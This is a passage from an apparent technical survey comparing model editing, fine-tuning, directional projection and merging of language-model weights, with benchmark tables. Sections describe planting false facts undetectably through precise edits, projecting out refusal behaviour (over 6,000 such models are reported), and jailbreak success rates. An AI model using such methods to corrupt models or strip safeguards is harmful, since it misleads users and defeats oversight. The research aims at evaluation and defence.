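C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant λ. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that λ sets how strongly the update retains old associations relative to the new ones. MEMIT's update is therefore a compromise between the two, whereas ROME forces the new value exactly. In the small example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the key's value only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with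 six billion weights, it changes six layers, and each closes part of the remaining gap.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a constraint. They take a large sample of keys to protect, K₀, typically from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and find the directions that those keys hardly use. A matrix P then removes everything from the update except those directions, so that

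$$(W+\Delta W\,P)\,K_0=WK_0$$

The protected keys return the same values however large the edit is. (The algebra is close to that of directional projection, which uses such a matrix to erase a direction instead of sparing others.)

If (1, 1) is the only protected key in the small example, AlphaEdit makes essentially the second edit above. If (0, 1) is protected too, no free direction is left and no edit is possible. Real matrices have thousands of directions, but the protected keys use almost all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the protected keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample.

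### How researchers test precision

The usual tests of model editing measure three things. Success is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it. The paraphrase score, also called generalisation, is how often the edit works on reworded versions of that prompt. Specificity is how often the answers to other questions stay the same.

To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Its specificity test uses prompts about neighbours of the edited subject, such as other physicists. An older test, zsRE, uses a randomly chosen fact instead and barely detects damage. Every editing method they tried left GPT-2 XL's specificity on zsRE between 23% and 25%, about where it started.

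These are the CounterFact results for single edits, in per cent:

| Model and method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
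| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

In 2022 this was good evidence for a separate class. ROME could carry the new fact over to paraphrases and leave neighbouring facts unchanged, whereas fine-tuning could do only one or the other. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

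The scoring is more lenient than it looks, because CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. A "fact" here is also narrower than what most people mean by the word. An edit that moves the Space Needle to another city doesn't change the answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, because that question starts from a different key, so changing both directions takes two edits.

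### Damage from repeated edits

ROME became less precise as edits accumulated. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to ten CounterFact edits in a row and began to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, its scores for success, paraphrases and specificity were all close to 50%. MEMIT inserted the same 10,000 facts in one batch and scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%, respectively.

New facts usually arrive over time, though. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT. But with both methods, specificity declined steadily, and the model eventually suddenly lost much of what it had learned.

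AlphaEdit was designed for this situation. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model and measured the result:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than the others, but it still lost about 22 points of specificity, despite a proof that its edits don't change protected knowledge. The proof covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those of the edited subject's neighbours. The neighbours' keys probably overlap with the subject's more than most keys do.

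Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores for Llama 3. They then continued to 10,000 edits, testing after every thousand. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits, the most the original study had tried, and declined after about 5,000. This decline would be expected if the edits gradually use up a limited supply of free directions, which AlphaEdit computes only once. The method also worked less consistently on newer models. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, 91.7% of edits succeeded, but specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

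The same study found that long runs of edits weakened refusal behaviour on XSTest, a test of which requests a model refuses, at least in models that were already reasonably capable. The edits concerned ordinary facts unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. A developer who has made thousands of edits therefore needs to repeat the refusal tests as well as the factual ones.

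### Does it matter where the fact is?

One argument for treating model editing as a separate class is that it first finds where a fact is stored and then changes it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this argument. A successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary or the best choice, and the paper reported that causal tracing was a poor guide to where editing works best. A plausible reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a strong enough addition can override an answer stored elsewhere in the model.

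ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, which roughly matched the layers that tracing had picked out. Later evidence makes this match look less important. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) separately fine-tuned 160 parts of Llama 3, five in each of its 32 layers, on 1,000 facts. Almost every part could learn the facts nearly perfectly. The choice of part made more difference to paraphrase scores, which peaked in early layers, and to general ability, which was harmed least by changes to single feed-forward matrices in later layers.

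Some researchers already edit models without tracing first. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used ROME to edit moral judgements in a default layer of GPT-2 XL.

### Fine-tuning as an editing method

The 160 trials were a step towards the larger claim that fine-tuning had looked like a poor editing method because researchers had been running it badly. They trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on without returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times. When Yang and colleagues changed only the training order to match, one fine-tuning method's success rate on 1,000 zsRE facts rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and a LoRA variant's rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training on several facts at a time then reduced the damage to the model's general ability.

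Their final version trains one part of one layer in this way. They compared it with six editing methods on 3,000 facts. These are some of the zsRE results for Llama 3, where general ability is the average score on five standard tests:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
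| Localised fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 33.7 points over the next best method. AlphaEdit barely worked on the other two models, with success rates on zsRE of 3.3% for Mistral-7B and 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning also coped with 100,000 facts in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, where 99.8% of the edits succeeded and general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. (AlphaEdit's scores are lower than in the original study partly because the test is stricter. The model has to write the whole answer itself, whereas in the usual test the grader supplies the earlier words of the correct answer.)

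Defenders of editing can point to CounterFact, where fine-tuning often did worse on paraphrases. It scored 33.2% on Llama 3, against 48.5% for MEMIT, and 11.8% on Qwen, against 40.9% for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the random text that MEMIT and AlphaEdit place before their prompts when they compute a new value. When they added similar text to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning overtook both methods. If their explanation is right, the editing methods' advantage came from the data rather than the update formula.

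A second reply is that the fine-tuned model saw all 3,000 facts repeatedly, while methods like AlphaEdit took them in sequence. Fine-tuning on a stream of new facts would require keeping the old ones and training on them again. This is probably a small inconvenience, since training took less than a second per fact.

The study's most important gap is that it tested general ability but not whether neighbouring facts stayed unchanged, which is where fine-tuning had failed in 2022. A model could keep its score in mathematics while describing every physicist as a doctor. The study also did not match the two kinds of change for rank and size. It shows that a formula isn't needed to insert facts reliably, but it leaves open whether a formula is better at preserving neighbouring facts.

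### When the old answer comes back

An edit can also pass the usual tests without replacing the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edited model correctly completes a sentence about who is president of the United States, but reverts to its pre-edit answer when the prompt begins with a question about whether Joe Biden is the president.

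The team put one of three kinds of text before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that mentions it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the old answer returned in Llama 3, and the range of specificity scores on the same data. All four methods succeeded 100% of the time on the plain prompt.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question | Specificity |
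|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 34–52 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 | 83–85 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 83–87 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 | 88–92 |

Xie and colleagues built this test from cases chosen because they showed the problem, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but don't give the rate for edits in general. Fine-tuning had the lowest figure in each column but also did the most damage to other facts. This may be because a precise edit changes one route to the old answer and leaves the others intact, while a blunter change disturbs several.

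The team's analysis of the models' activations fits this explanation. When the extra text came first, certain attention components in later layers brought the old answer back into the computation, even though the edit had changed an earlier feed-forward matrix. Similar components were active when supposedly unlearned information reappeared. So describing a fact as stored in a feed-forward block is incomplete.

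This is evidence against describing an edit as replacing a fact, but it does little to distinguish editing from fine-tuning, which has the same fault to a lesser degree. If a developer edits a model to hide a dangerous fact, the safety tests should include prompts that mention the original answer, because asking the question alone may give a falsely reassuring result.

### Is the formula the important part?

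On this evidence, "editing" mostly describes a small change to a few matrices, constrained to limit its effect on other inputs. Training can also produce such a change, and the fine-tuning method described earlier, which freezes coordinates important for refusal, uses a similar constraint.

A formula can make an edit easier to locate afterwards. ROME's change has exactly rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer. But this advantage comes from the change's rank, which a record can state directly, and MEMIT's changes for larger batches don't have rank one.

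It seems better to treat precision as a measured attribute of a change than to make editing its own class. Unlike the label "edit", a useful record would list which layers changed, which inputs the method was meant to spare, how many edits came before, and how the model scored on neighbouring facts. The matched comparison proposed earlier could still reverse this judgement if it showed that formulas protect neighbouring facts better.

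### Edits aimed at safety behaviour

The formulas don't require the new value to be a fact, and some researchers have used small, direct changes to weights to make models safer. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) altered a small subset of weights using about as much computation as running the model. Toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output, fell by up to 90.0% on the RealToxicityPrompts prompt set and by 49.2% on ToxiGen. The models kept their general ability in common sense, question answering and mathematics. Wang and colleagues report that the approach can also make a model more resistant to prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

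*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) addresses the problem that models that refuse dangerous requests in English often answer them in languages with less training data. The team looked for "safety neurons", individual activations in the feed-forward blocks that differ most between harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English ones made models safer in several languages, but helped less in languages whose safety neurons overlapped little with the English set.

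They therefore computed a change to the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful request in Bengali, say, would produce roughly the activations that the same request produces in English. The change minimises

$$\|X_h\,\Delta W-D\|^2+\gamma\,\|X_s\,\Delta W\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

X_h holds the activations for harmful requests, and D is the difference between them and the English pattern. X_s holds the activations for harmless requests, and the second term limits the change's effect on them. The last term keeps the change small, and the team also limits the change's rank. MEMIT solves nearly the same problem for facts, but it aims for new answers instead of refusals.

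They tested the edited models on 313 harmful requests, translated by machine into each language, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit:

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
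| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most cases, but both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew, and Bengali remained the weakest language. Liang and colleagues also compared the edit with MPO, a form of preference training that uses English as its reference. Averaged across languages, the edit did better on both Llama models and MPO did better on all five Qwen models. Combining the two methods gave the best average on all seven models, so the edit is probably more useful as an addition to safety training than as a substitute.

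Further tests on Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the reference texts used to compute the edit mattered far more than its rank or the choice of neurons. Without the edit, 28.3% of answers were unsafe. With it, the figure stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% as the rank varied from 4 to 512. Choosing the safety neurons by a different method gave 14.9%, slightly better than the team's own choice, so here too the exact location seems not to have been critical. When the team left out one of the two sets of reference texts, unsafe answers rose to 68.6% and the mathematics score fell from 18.4% to 0.1%.

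With both sets in place, general ability usually changed little, although Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on a knowledge test. The tests covered mathematics and knowledge but not needless refusals, which could well increase when an edit pushes activations towards a refusal pattern.

### Deliberately false edits

People can also use the same methods to make a model worse on purpose. Meng and colleagues warn in both their ROME paper and their later MEMIT paper that someone could use editing to insert false or damaging information into a model. Results on the CounterFact benchmark give an idea of how reliably this works, because all the statements inserted in its tests are false.

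Precision makes such an edit harder to notice. If somebody changes only one drug dose in a medical model, the model will do as well as before on general tests, and a hospital that downloads it will probably find the error only by asking about that drug. The model may also add convincing details that were not in the edit. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister. Tests on neighbouring facts would also miss a broader change in behaviour, like the one that followed narrow fine-tuning on insecure code.

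## Is projecting out a direction a class of its own?

A model edit usually changes one fact, while directional projection removes a whole concept, such as gender or abusive language, from the output of chosen matrices. Projection relies on the finding that language models represent many concepts, at least roughly, as directions in their activation space. For example, the activations for sentences about women lie, on average, further along a certain direction than those for sentences about men.

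### Removing one direction

The idea is older than chatbots. Stanczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, trace it to a 2015 algorithm that removed gender dimensions from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. To make the same change permanently in a weight matrix W, take a direction d of length one and compute

$$W'=(I-dd^{\top})W$$

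Here I is the identity matrix, and ddᵀ picks out the part of an output that lies along d. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix produces the output (1, 2). The amount along d is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the part to remove is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The amount along d is now 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0, so a second projection changes nothing.

A factor a between 0 and 1 gives a partial version:

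$$W'=W-a\,dd^{\top}W$$

With a = 0.5 the output becomes (0.34, 1.12), and half of the original 2.2 remains along d. Someone who knows d and a can in principle reverse this change, but not a full projection, because the component along d is lost. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar partial method for BERT, an older language model. The method weakens several gender directions, each in proportion to how well it seems to capture gender.

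Adding the term instead of subtracting it amplifies the concept. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used this to make five models more concise, which cut their average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Amplification multiplies what is already in the output, so it can't introduce a concept that the output lacks.

### When is a concept gone?

A linear classifier predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as erased if no linear classifier can predict it better than one that ignores the activations. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every label.

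If the averages of two groups differ by δ, a matrix therefore has to send δ to zero. Many matrices do that, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

$$P=I-\delta u^{\top},\qquad u=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the groups differ only in the first of two numbers, so δ = (1, 0), and let

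$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary projection would set the first number to zero, which is a mean squared change of 2 if the activations average zero overall. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the second, which is correlated with it but has the same average in both groups. This halves the mean squared change to 1. The replacement is still a projection, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is an oblique one. LEACE also adds a constant that keeps the overall average activation unchanged.

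Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT's activations for short biographies. A classifier identified each person's profession correctly 79.3% of the time before erasure and 77.3% after. The typical gap between women and men in how often it was right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team refitted the classifier to the altered activations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

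This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about predicting gender, not the fairness of a profession classifier. The proof also covers only linear classifiers, while the later layers of a language model are non-linear. Even among linear methods, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank members of one group above the other when the group averages are equal. So it seems safer to say that a projection removes one way of reading a concept than that it removes the concept.

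### Gender in the weights

In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) changed the weights of Meta's LLaMA models to project out gender. Their method, DAMA, made changes of much higher rank than one. In the smallest model, it removed 256 directions from a feed-forward matrix in each of nine layers. They compared DAMA with LoRA and with MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. They used both to try to make the model choose a pronoun at random after a mention of a profession.

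The first two columns below show how strongly a profession's stereotype, and its factual gender if it has one, shifted the model between "he" and "she". The third gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that contradict them in WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

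| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype | Factual gender | WinoBias gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 40.5 | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 | 28.9 |

DAMA nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes for professions that the team had not used to compute the change, and it damaged general language ability much less than LoRA did. But it also removed most of the model's response to factual gender, so the word "king" would no longer make "he" much more likely than "she".

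The same researchers tried to separate the two signals in *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025). They extended LEACE from activations to weight matrices, and proved that erasing stereotypes leaves factual gender untouched if, among other conditions, the two lie in perpendicular directions. They considered these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model. Their practical method, 2DAMA, lacks this guarantee. They chose which directions to erase by comparing how strongly each relates to stereotypes and to factual gender.

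Across three Llama models, 2DAMA reduced the stereotype effect by 45% to 51% and the factual effect by 36% to 40%. That is better than losing almost all of the factual signal, but the two effects still largely fell together. Scores on two sets of science questions dropped by 0.5 to 3.6 points. A projection can remove a direction exactly and still affect more than the intended concept, if the model also uses that direction for something else.

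### What sets a projection apart?

The best argument for a separate class is that a projection adds no new content. Applied to the matrix W from the earlier sections, the example direction gives

$$\Delta W=-dd^{\top}W=-\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.0&2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Once someone has chosen d, the existing weights determine everything else. A projection can only remove something, whereas fine-tuning brings in information from its training data and an edit brings in a new value for the chosen fact. It also doesn't matter which end of the direction is unwanted, because −d gives the same matrix as d, but training requires information about which of two answers is better.

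A projection also affects a much wider range of inputs than an edit is supposed to. It changes the output for every input whose original output has a component along d. In the example, the input (6, −5) is unaffected because its output, (12, −9), is perpendicular to d, but most inputs are affected. This breadth probably helped DAMA with unfamiliar professions. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that MEMIT failed to generalise because it alters the particular associations chosen for the edit. However, the comparison didn't match the methods for rank or size, so it can't show that projecting was the reason.

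The lack of gradient training is a weaker argument for treating projection as its own class, because finding the direction can involve gradient descent even though applying the projection formula doesn't. DAMA used 20 steps of gradient descent to compute the output vectors from which it derived its directions. ROME similarly searches for a new value before applying its formula.

### Projections inside edits and adapters

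The ΔW above has rank one, so LoRA can express it exactly. If B is the column −(0.6, 0.8) and A is the row (2.0, 2.4), then BA equals ΔW. A developer could publish the two vectors as an adapter, and users could add or remove it as they would any other adapter. The file's format would not show that a formula had produced the vectors.

The kinship with editing is closer still. ROME's update replaces the value that W gives for a key k with a new value v*. It does so using a vector u, scaled so that uᵀk = 1, and one can rearrange it as

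$$W'=W+(v^*-Wk)u^{\top}=W(I-ku^{\top})+v^*u^{\top}$$

The first term is a projection, because I − kuᵀ sends k to zero and applying it again has no further effect. The second term inserts the new value. This kind of edit therefore erases one association and writes another in its place.

In the first ROME example, W was the identity, k and u were both (1, 0), and v* was (0, 1). The two steps are

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

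which is the same result as before. If v* were zero, only the projection would remain. ROME also calculates u from k and the covariance of the keys in the same way that LEACE calculates it from δ and the covariance of the activations, apart from LEACE's adjustment for the average. Both use the covariance to limit side effects on ordinary inputs.

The two projections act on different sides of the weight matrix W. ROME's multiplies W on the right and changes how the matrix responds to one input direction. Directional projection multiplies W on the left and changes what the matrix can produce for any input, which is why it usually has broader effects. Classifying changes by side is more informative than separating "edits" from "projections", since a developer could put an erasing step on either side.

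### Run time or storage

A program can also apply a projection to the activations while the model runs. If h is an activation vector, the projected version is

$$h'=h-d(d^{\top}h)$$

For a matrix that turns z into h = Wz, projecting the direction d out of h gives (W − ddᵀW)z, which is the output of the altered matrix W − ddᵀW. Glass and colleagues use this identity to explain why a developer can store the projection in the weights. Projecting the activations and altering the weights give the same result on every input, apart from rounding, if they cover the same activations. LEACE exists in both forms, since 2DAMA stores a version of it in the weights.

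The most common form of steering is different because it adds a constant. In the earlier example, it added (3, 6) to every activation. No weight matrix can do that, because a matrix always turns the input (0, 0) into (0, 0), while steering turns it into (3, 6). Some layers also have a bias, which is a list of numbers they add to every output, and a developer could store the constant there instead. The same applies to the constant in LEACE.

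The difference between a projection built into the weights and one applied to activations at run time is where it is stored, although Afdideh and colleagues treat projection and activation steering as separate mechanisms. An operator can switch off a run-time projection for a particular request or recompute the direction after later training. A stored projection needs no special software and reaches everyone who downloads the model. As with merging an adapter, these differences don't affect the answers, so a classification meant to predict behaviour should group the two together.

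### Less toxicity, more refusal

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) reduced toxic language with a projection method called ProFS. It removes directions associated with toxicity from feed-forward matrices in the upper layers, two per layer in GPT-2 and ten in larger models. They compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

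ProFS lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium from 48.0% to 26.8% on prompts chosen to provoke abuse, while DPO lowered it to about 36%. ProFS used 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, a quarter as many as DPO, and even 50 pairs reduced toxicity markedly. ProFS made the model slightly less fluent, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left perplexity almost unchanged. In four larger models, ProFS lowered average scores on seven ability tests by at most 0.6 points.

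ProFS was also almost unaffected when the team swapped the labels on half of the sentence pairs, whereas DPO performed worse. Projecting out a direction removes it whichever way it points, and a mislabelled pair still points along the same line, only backwards. This tolerance for mislabelling could be useful because people often disagree about what counts as toxic.

A projection can also remove most of a model's refusals, apparently with little harm to its other abilities. Glass and colleagues report that it lowered the average refusal rate of five models from 90% to 6%. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024.

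Rank-one changes can also strengthen refusals. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues applied ROSI, a rank-one addition to the weights, to nine models with ordinary safety training and four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. The table shows some of the results before and after the change, in per cent. The first column covers 550 plainly harmful requests and the second 512 ordinary instructions. The third gives the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

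| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 98.5 → 88.9 |
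| Dolphin, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 → 86.0 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 96.7 → 70.4 |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.0 → 82.8 |
| Dolphin, Mistral-24B | 64.4 → 92.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 87.5 → 63.2 |

Every model became safer on these measures, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the thirteen. The Dolphin results suggest that ROSI can restore refusals to a model without retraining it. But after the change, the Dolphin version of Llama-3.1-8B refused every plain request and still complied with 82.8% of the disguised ones, so a perfect score on direct requests is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined user. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend ROSI as a supplement to other safeguards.

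Needless refusals increased most in the smallest model, which went from declining 1.4% of ordinary instructions to declining 8.6%. These figures may understate needless refusals in practice, because most ordinary instructions don't sound dangerous. Harmless questions about medicines or explosives would be a harder test.

### The choice of direction

Two projections can have the same rank but very different effects. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the activations at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. When they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen directions at each layer, the error stayed at 0.69.

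The removal method also matters. Another projection method, which does not adjust for correlations between activations, raised the error to 3.24, worse than guessing each word from its overall frequency. In BERT, an older method removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information, while LEACE needed to remove only 17.

Uppaal and colleagues found a similar problem. ProFS deliberately spares a direction associated with very common words. Without that precaution, GPT-2's toxicity fell further, to 9.9%, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it produced nonsense, which is rarely toxic.

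The ProFS paper also argues that ProFS resembles a single, less noisy step of DPO. It shows that, in a simplified model, DPO's first step depends on much the same differences between toxic and harmless text as the projection does. In GPT-2, that step overlapped with the toxic directions far more than a random matrix would. This is some evidence that training and projection can change the weights in related ways, but it covers only the first step, and a full training run may change them differently.

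If a change is a projection, an engineer knows that the altered matrix produces no output along d, whatever the input. Editing offers no comparable guarantee, so projection has a somewhat better claim to its own name. But the guarantee covers only the altered matrix, so a projection is probably best recorded as a computed low-rank change, with a note of which concept it targeted, how many directions it removed, how strongly and in which layers. The note is needed because "projection" alone would describe DAMA, ProFS and the removal of a random direction equally well.

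## Where do merging, pruning and quantisation belong?

People use fine-tuning, editing and projection to change how a single model behaves. Merging usually starts from several models. Developers usually prune or quantise a model to save memory without changing its behaviour. A difference in the number of starting models or in the intended effect on behaviour could justify a separate class if it helped to predict what happens to safety.

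### Task vectors

Most merging methods work with task vectors, the weight differences from fine-tuning runs:

$$\tau=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad W'=W_{\text{base}}+\lambda\tau$$

Ilharco and colleagues proposed adding and subtracting such vectors in 2022. The number λ sets how much of the change to apply. If two base weights are (1.0, 2.0) and fine-tuning moves them to (1.3, 1.8), then τ = (0.3, −0.2), and subtracting it with λ = 1 gives (0.7, 2.2). To make a model forget a behaviour, a developer can train a copy to do more of it, then subtract that copy's task vector from the original weights. Adding several vectors can improve several skills at once.

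Language models are not linear, so the opposite change in the weights may not have the opposite effect on behaviour. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simple yes-or-no tasks, that adding works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and that subtracting works when they are unrelated or contradictory. The guarantee for subtraction does not cover aligned tasks, which is a problem for unlearning because someone who wants a model to forget dangerous chemistry usually wants it to keep the rest of chemistry.

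### Changes that conflict

Merging adds up task vectors from several models. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common methods as one formula:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i f(\tau_i)$$

Here λᵢ is the share taken from model i, and f is the operation the method applies to each task vector before adding it. Plain averaging of two models leaves the vectors unchanged and sets both shares to ½. Suppose fine-tuning changed the same two weights by τ_A = (0.6, 0.1) in one model and τ_B = (−0.6, 0.3) in the other. The average change is (0, 0.2). The two large changes to the first weight cancel, which returns it to its original value, so the merged model may lose the skills that both models gained from fine-tuning.

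Other methods handle such conflicts differently:

- TIES drops the smallest changes. For each remaining weight it then picks the sign with more total change behind it and averages only the changes with that sign. If model B had lowered the first weight by 0.4 instead of 0.6, averaging would give +0.1 and TIES would give +0.6.
- DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. With half of them dropped, τ_A might become (1.2, 0). Fewer changes then collide.
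- Fisher merging takes an average weighted by how much each model seems to depend on each weight. If the first weight matters nine times as much to model A, the result is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Merged behaviours can still conflict after these rules have resolved the numerical conflicts. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging methods did not resolve the tension between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

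All of this assumes that the models share an ancestor. Take a small network whose first matrix passes on two positive inputs unchanged and whose second matrix, (1, −1), subtracts the second from the first. A second network could store the same two internal units in the opposite order:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\ (1,-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ (-1,1)$$

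Both networks compute x₁ − x₂. The average of their second matrices is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Models fine-tuned from one base keep their units in the same order and usually stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound on how much worse than its parents an average can be:

$$\mathcal L(W_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(W_1)+\mathcal L(W_2)\big)\le\frac{c}{8}\,\|W_1-W_2\|^2$$

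The loss 𝓛 measures error, and c limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the parent models quadruples the maximum error that merging can add. Whether a merge works at all therefore depends on whether the models share an ancestor, much as the transfer of hidden traits does in distillation.

### Weight steering and sycophancy

Cancellation can also be useful. Contrastive weight steering, introduced in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts with two small fine-tuning runs on the same model. One run trains a behaviour and the other trains its opposite. Subtracting the second weight difference from the first gives a direction for the behaviour:

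$$\tau_{\text{behaviour}}=\tau_{+}-\tau_{-}$$

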